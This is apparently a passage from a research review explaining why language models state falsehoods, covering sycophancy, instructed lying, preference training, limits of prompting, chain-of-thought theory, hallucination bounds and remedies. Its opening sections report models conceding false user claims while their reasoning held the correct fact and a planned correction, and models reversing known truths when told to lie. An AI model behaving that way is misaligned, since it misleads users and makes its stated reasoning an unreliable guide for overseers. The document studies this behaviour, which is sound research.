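Models sometimes go along with a false claim even when their written reasoning contains the correct fact. One SPINE question assumed that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but it gave in at the twelfth turn. Its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a planned correction, but the reply left the correction out. Among cases where a model gave in to a false assumption and its reasoning was available, the reasoning still contained the correct fact 50% of the time for Claude and 83% for Gemini and DeepSeek.

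*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) measured which attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, responded most strongly to false statements in each of 12 open models. The heads that responded most strongly when a model judged a statement on its own overlapped by 40–87% with those that responded when a user expressed a false opinion. This suggests that a model uses many of the same heads to register the error in both situations.

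Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging facts, which went from 69% to 70%. The model therefore seems to have other ways of judging a statement, and to need these heads mainly to avoid deferring to the user. This result carries over only partly to models with 70 billion weights. Silencing the heads in those models did not show that the heads were necessary, although removing a related signal from Llama 3.3 70B raised sycophancy by 27 points.

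Telling a model to lie tests more directly whether it can know the truth and state the opposite. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" incorrectly. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have distinguished true statements from false ones to be wrong so often. Mistral 7B mostly didn't follow the instruction, and its accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%.

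Long and colleagues trained probes that could predict the model's answer from its activations about halfway through its layers, whether the prompt asked for truth or lies. They infer that the model keeps the factual information and reverses the answer later. The prediction alone doesn't prove this, because they trained the probes to predict the word the model would output, not whether the statement was true. They also found that neutral prompts and prompts asking for honesty produced similar activations, while the instruction to lie changed the activations substantially in the early and middle layers. In Pandey's tests, the attention heads involved in instructed lying partly overlapped with those involved in sycophancy.

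### How training rewards agreement

Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same message, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five commercial assistants on four kinds of task. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports their conclusion that sycophancy probably comes from this kind of training rather than a quirk of one system. Raters can reward agreement because they share the user's mistake, don't check the facts, or find a correction less helpful.

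A small bias among raters can become a strong habit in the model. A common reward model assumes that raters prefer reply $A$ to reply $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards. Suppose $A$ agrees with a false claim, $B$ corrects it, and raters choose $A$ 60% of the time. The difference in reward is then $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. In the standard form of this training, the best possible policy multiplies the model's original odds of giving $A$ rather than $B$ by

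$$e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is about 57. A model that originally agreed half the time would end up agreeing 98% of the time, even though four raters in ten preferred the correction.

Training can also reward models for resisting false claims. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resisted stereotypes better than false claims about ordinary facts because developers explicitly train them not to endorse stereotypes but have no equivalent training for defending facts. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

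Instruction tuning may also conflict with faithfulness to a supplied text. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first trained LLaMA-7B to answer from documents and then tuned it on general instructions. Its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. When they took Vicuna-7B, which was already a chat model, and trained it to answer from documents, its faithfulness improved but its instruction-following score fell from 0.79 to 0.49.

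Much of this trade-off came from training on one skill at a time. When the researchers mixed both kinds of data, Vicuna scored 0.80 for faithfulness and 0.75 for following instructions, close to the best result for each skill alone. In their remedy, RESET, the model trained on mixed data writes several answers to each training question. Automatic judges score the answers for faithfulness, instruction following and task performance, and the model trains again on the best ones. With just 2,000 selected answers, its scores rose to 0.92 for faithfulness and 0.77 for following instructions.

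Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, compared seven tuned models with their base models. They report that instruction tuning generally improved faithfulness but not factual accuracy. Their scores show a weaker contrast, since faithfulness rose in five of the seven models and factual accuracy rose in four. The faithfulness score also included tests of instruction-following, which instruction tuning should improve almost by definition. These results don't contradict Wu and colleagues' results, because the leaderboard's models started from general training and had no specialised skill in using documents to lose.

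Both studies used models that are now outdated, and neither shows that compliance and truth will always conflict. Later training has reduced sycophancy in some models. Pandey reports that it fell tenfold between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which share a base model but had different further training. The attention heads that responded to false statements were still there, so the update seems to have changed how the model responded to errors more than its ability to detect them.

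### When a model should accept a false premise

A model that rejected every false statement would be useless for many legitimate tasks. A novelist may want a story in which Napoleon won at Waterloo, and a student may need to solve a problem in base eight, where 7 + 1 = 10. A user may also know about an event that happened after the model's training ended. In these cases the model is right to follow what the user says, and some of what researchers count as failure could be a reasonable reading of the request.

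This objection applies best to the default condition in the mathematics experiment, where a model could take the supplied equations as part of the exercise. It doesn't explain the errors that remained after Feng and colleagues told models to correct the equations. The models also didn't reliably follow the false information when told to, so they would be unreliable at working within a deliberately false premise too. Nothing marked the letter about drugs as fiction, and patients who read it might stop taking a safe medicine.

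Users who object to an answer are sometimes right. Kim and colleagues count any change of answer as sycophancy, even when a wrong answer becomes right. A better measure would reward a model for changing its wrong answers and keeping its right ones. Of the ten models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, though it changed most answers of both kinds.

Users can help by labelling a premise, as in "For this story, assume that Napoleon won." For prompts without such a label, a developer can tell the model to point out a doubtful claim in one sentence and then do the task. This barely inconveniences a novelist. It would work poorly for the drug letter, because someone could copy the letter without the warning, so the model should decline to write it.

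## Limits that come from the architecture and the weights

A model that resists every false claim in its prompt can still answer wrongly, because a prompt doesn't change the model's architecture or its weights. Researchers sometimes blame "the architecture" for failures that prompting doesn't fix, as Sakib and colleagues did in their test of medical terms. The architecture determines how many layers the network has, how they connect and what each can compute, while training sets the weights. A limit of the architecture holds for every possible set of weights, but a limit of a particular trained model might disappear with different training. The reversal curse, for example, seems to be a limit of trained models, because different training can reduce it without changing the architecture.

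### Why some problems need written steps

Most large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention collects information from earlier tokens, and a small network processes it. A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so a model with 80 layers does at most 80 rounds of computation before it produces the next token, however hard the question is.

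Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 numbered drawers, each containing a slip with the number of another drawer. The user asks which drawer you reach if you start at drawer 7 and follow the slips 500 times. Each lookup depends on the one before it. In principle, the model could shorten this to about nine rounds by working out where two moves lead from each drawer, then four, then eight. But longer chains still need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers. If it writes down each drawer number as it goes, each token requires only one lookup.

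Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, turned this idea into a theorem. They measure the difficulty of a problem by the size of the Boolean circuit that solves it, meaning the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to turn the input into an answer. If circuits with about $T(n)$ gates solve a problem for inputs of length $n$, then a transformer with a constant number of layers can solve it by writing about $T(n)$ intermediate tokens. In symbols,

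$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1].$$

The left side is the set of problems that such circuits solve. The right side is the set that transformers solve with $T(n)$ written steps, where the length of the list of numbers representing each token grows with $\log n$ and each number has a fixed precision.

In the proof, the model computes one gate per token. The token's position determines which gate comes next and which two earlier values it needs. Attention fetches those values, the small network combines them, and the model writes the result. The result then enters the bottom layer as input, so the model can use every layer to process it when computing the next token.

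Without written steps, a transformer of this kind can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth circuits. Even deciding whether a long string of bits has an odd number of ones is outside this class. Li and colleagues prove that the model is still limited to AC⁰ with a number of steps proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the input's length in tokens. For 1,000 tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about ten. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly finds that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, but that a number proportional to the input's length makes the model meaningfully more powerful on serial problems.

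These results assume that the number of layers stays constant while the input grows, that the model rounds after every arithmetic operation, and that it may have different weights for each input length. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them or that any particular chatbot has them. If the precision can grow with $\log n$, the advantage of written steps also depends on a standard conjecture about circuits. Because the theorem is about ever longer inputs, it can't settle whether a given model needs written steps for a chain of 20 references.

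Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to track repeated shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, the models' accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing, but with steps they performed well. Models trained to predict the same intermediate results, but not allowed to build on what they had written, didn't solve the task. The benefit therefore came from reusing the written results and not just from the extra training information.

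The theory also helps explain the mixed results with filler text. A row of dots gives a model more places to work in parallel, but the dots don't return a result to the bottom layer. They can therefore help a model add two recalled numbers but can't replace written steps in a long chain of reasoning.

Few simple factual errors come from this limit. Recalling who wrote *Emma* doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps, so if a model gets it wrong, the problem is probably in its weights.

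### What prompts can and cannot make a model do

Much of the theory of prompting concerns soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that software inserts where the model would normally have the vectors for words. Nobody can type them. Prefix-tuning, a related method, adds trained vectors inside the attention layers. Both methods offer more freedom than a text prompt, which can only use the vectors of a fixed vocabulary.

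Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that even these methods can do less than full fine-tuning, because they can't change how an attention layer divides its attention among the words of the user's text. Suppose a layer's normal output is $o$, and a prefix with the vector $v$ takes a share $\alpha$ of the attention. The new output is

$$o' = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha v.$$

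If two words had 60% and 40% of the attention and the prefix takes half, they keep 30% and 20%, still a ratio of three to two. The prefix can only weaken the original output and add something to it.

This ratio stays fixed only while the layer receives the same input. A prefix changes the output of one layer and so the input of the next, which can then distribute its attention differently. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably, though prefix-tuning still performed badly. Longer prefixes changed the patterns more but risked making the model give too little weight to the input itself.

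*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains when a good prompt should exist. It treats a trained model as a predictor trained on many tasks that uses the prompt to infer which one it faces. In theory, a long enough prompt can make the model nearly optimal for any single task that its training covered. If the target is a mixture of tasks, or a task that requires new behaviour, the developer may have to change the weights.

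They tested this on small networks trained to predict flips of coins, each with a random bias. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the best such predictor gives the next head a probability of

$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

Someone can prepare a model for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time by putting sample flips in the prompt. Two heads and eight tails bring its predicted chance of heads to 25%, and 20 heads and 80 tails bring it to 20.6%.

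Now suppose the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal chances of each. With no prompt, the model predicts a 92% chance of heads after seeing ten heads, although the true chance is at most 80%. A prompt of ten heads and ten tails makes the model adjust too slowly. After one more head, it predicts 52%, while the ideal prediction is 68%. No series of flips can make it predict as if only two biases were possible. Soft prompts couldn't fully solve this problem either, but training the weights could.

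Genewein and colleagues write that it's hard to say which tasks are new to a leading language model, because nobody knows exactly what its training covered. They cite experiments by Petrov and colleagues in which prefix-tuning could bring out skills a model already had but couldn't teach it new ones. Prompts can still supply new facts. A model can use a document in the prompt to answer questions about an unfamiliar company because it already has the skill of finding answers in a text.

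#### Models that a prompt can fully control

Other theorems seem to show the opposite. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes a similar result for prefix vectors and continuous functions. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that soft prompts can make even a single attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate a broad class of smooth functions.

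The results are compatible because they make claims about different models. If $F$ is a model, $P$ a prompt, $x$ a question and $g$ the task of giving the right answer to every question, the theorem in *Ask, and it shall be given* has the form

$$\exists F\;\forall g\;\exists P:\; F(P,x)=g(x)\ \text{ for all } x.$$

It says that a suitable model exists. The limits on prompting concern a given trained model $F_0$ and have the form

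$$\exists g\;\forall P:\; F_0(P,x)\neq g(x)\ \text{ for some } x.$$

Both can be true if the trained model isn't the specially built one, just as the existence of computers that can run any program doesn't mean a pocket calculator can.

The specially built transformer works much like a computer that runs the prompt as its program. It would give the venue of Oasis's first gig only if the prompt contained the venue or a way to work it out. The same is true of Hsu and Lai's random network, where the soft prompt encodes the target function and the network only has to average the relevant parts of it.

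Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, for some sets of questions, every transformer has at least one set of answers that no ordinary text prompt can elicit if the prompt's length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers. They explain that this doesn't contradict the more optimistic theorems, which use soft prompts or specially constructed models. They also prove that finding the best text prompt of limited length is NP-hard, so no known efficient method for automatic prompt search is guaranteed to find it every time.

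One argument is that there are fewer short prompts than long answers. The same reasoning applies to facts missing from a model's weights. Specifying 1,000 arbitrary birthdays takes about 8,500 bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 16.6 bits, so a prompt needs at least 513 tokens to make the model give all the dates correctly, far more than an instruction such as "You are an expert biographer" contains.

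Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough prompt makes a model give almost the same answer to different questions, because each word of the question receives a smaller share of the attention as the prompt grows. The theorem doesn't give the length at which this happens in a real model, and the models in Eliav's test still recalled nearly all the supplied facts at 64,000 tokens.

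### Why calibrated models invent rare facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a reason for factual errors that would apply to any architecture. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no rule predicts. It assumes that the model is calibrated, which here means roughly that it produces statements with probabilities that match how often such statements occur in the kind of text it learned from.

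Suppose that the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. A standard statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, then predicts that about 20% of further statements from the same source would give birthdays that the training text didn't include. A calibrated model therefore has to reserve about 20% of its probability for birthdays it has never seen. Since it can't tell which of 365 dates is right for each person, nearly all of that probability goes to false dates. If $N_1$ of $n$ statements give a fact that appears only once, then

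$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{N_1}{n} - \text{miscalibration},$$

apart from some small corrections.

The argument doesn't predict errors on arithmetic, which follows rules, or on facts that appear many times in the training text. When a model gets either wrong, the cause must be something else, such as a failure of recall or too few written steps.

A chatbot can also avoid the bound by abstaining, because "I don't know" isn't a false statement. If it abstains far more often than its training text does, it is no longer calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. It can still correctly estimate its chance of being right by giving each date a probability of 1 in 365, and then decline to pick one. Retrieval can also avoid the bound, because the model can read the date in a document instead of guessing.

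### Changing the weights instead of the prompt

If a model stores a fact but seldom recalls it, developers can try to make recall more reliable through training. Yang and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning on three open models, which had to answer without writing any reasoning. To keep the models from just learning the test answers, the researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions.

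| Model | Natural Questions, before → after | SimpleQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% → 46.4% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8% → 36.9% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4% → 34.1% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

On Natural Questions, the trained Qwen model did about as well as an untrained version with ten times as many weights, which scored 34.6%.

Prompting the original models to think step by step and recall relevant knowledge before answering helped some models on some tests, but the gains were far smaller than those from reinforcement learning. Taking the most common of 32 answers barely helped. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers changed the Natural Questions scores by less than 3 points, so learning what kind of answer to give doesn't alone explain the gains from reinforcement learning.

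The training seems to have made stored facts easier to reach without adding new ones. Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question. Of the questions a model first answered wrongly, training corrected about 52% when the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times among the samples, but only 6–13% when it had never appeared. With 256 attempts per question, the original models could already produce most of the facts that the trained models gave in one.

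Reinforcement learning has a limit similar to that of step-by-step prompts, because both depend largely on what the weights already contain. On SimpleQA, for example, the three models were so rarely right that there was little to reward. All three are older models without a built-in reasoning mode, so a newer reasoning model might gain more from prompting and less from this training.

#### Damage that prompts could not repair

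Training can also create errors. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to notice altered numbers. In one example, the evidence gives an unemployment rate of 3.5%, but the altered claim gives it as "six percent". The model's accuracy on true claims that such changes had made false rose from 62.8% to 97.7%. GPT-5.4 Pro, without extra training, scored 74.0%.

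These averages include claims in which the researchers had replaced the number with "####". They labelled these claims false, though "incomplete" might be fairer. Based on the study's sample counts, excluding them would give averages of about 77% before training, 97% after training and 87% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The training still helped a lot, but the gap with the commercial model would be much smaller.

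The researchers then kept the claims the same and changed the evidence, using pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a real edit. A model passed only if it judged the claim correctly against both versions.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model | 84.3% |
| Trained on altered claims | 54.5% |
| Same trained model, told to compare the numbers step by step | 46.2% |
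| Same trained model, shown examples of mismatched numbers | 53.7% |
| Same trained model, told how to check "more than" and similar limits | 69.2% |
| Trained on altered claims and altered evidence | 97.2% |

The trained model had learned to check whether two numbers were close, so it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". A prompt that described this mistake recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Adding examples of altered evidence to the training removed the problem and slightly improved on the result for altered claims.

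The prompts may have failed partly because the trained model no longer followed instructions well. It gave only a short verdict under every prompt, including the one that required reasoning. The original model wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning for each claim, which probably explains some of its lead. Aarnes and Setty tried the three prompts only on the trained model in this test, so the results don't show how much they would help a model that still follows instructions.

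They also trained a soft prompt on the altered claims. It scored only 35.8%, worse than no training at all, but they reused the settings from the weight training without tuning them for soft prompts, so the result is only weak evidence that the task requires changing the weights.

### When a tool is the better remedy

The theorem about written steps implies that a transformer could carry out a long calculation correctly, but real models make mistakes. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, it will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. A calculator or a short program avoids this problem, and a database query can follow the chain of 500 drawers exactly.

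Search is usually a better remedy than training for facts missing from the weights, because updating a searchable collection is much easier than retraining the model whenever the facts change.

| Cause of the error | Prompt | Training | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stores the fact but doesn't recall it | Asking for reasoning often helps | Rewarding correct answers can help more | Search can supply the fact |
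| The weights don't contain the fact | Helps only if the prompt contains the answer | Can add the fact, but it may go out of date | Search is usually the best choice |
| The calculation is long | Written steps help, but mistakes accumulate | Can make each step more reliable | A calculator or program is usually the best choice |
| The model applies the wrong rule | A clear statement of the rule may help | Works if the examples cover the case | Code can apply an exact rule |

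A tool can remove one source of error and leave another. For the film claim, the model would still have to read the two amounts and recognise that "more than" sets a minimum. Code could then compare 24.9 with 25 correctly every time, but if the model passed it the wrong amount or comparison, it would return a wrong verdict.
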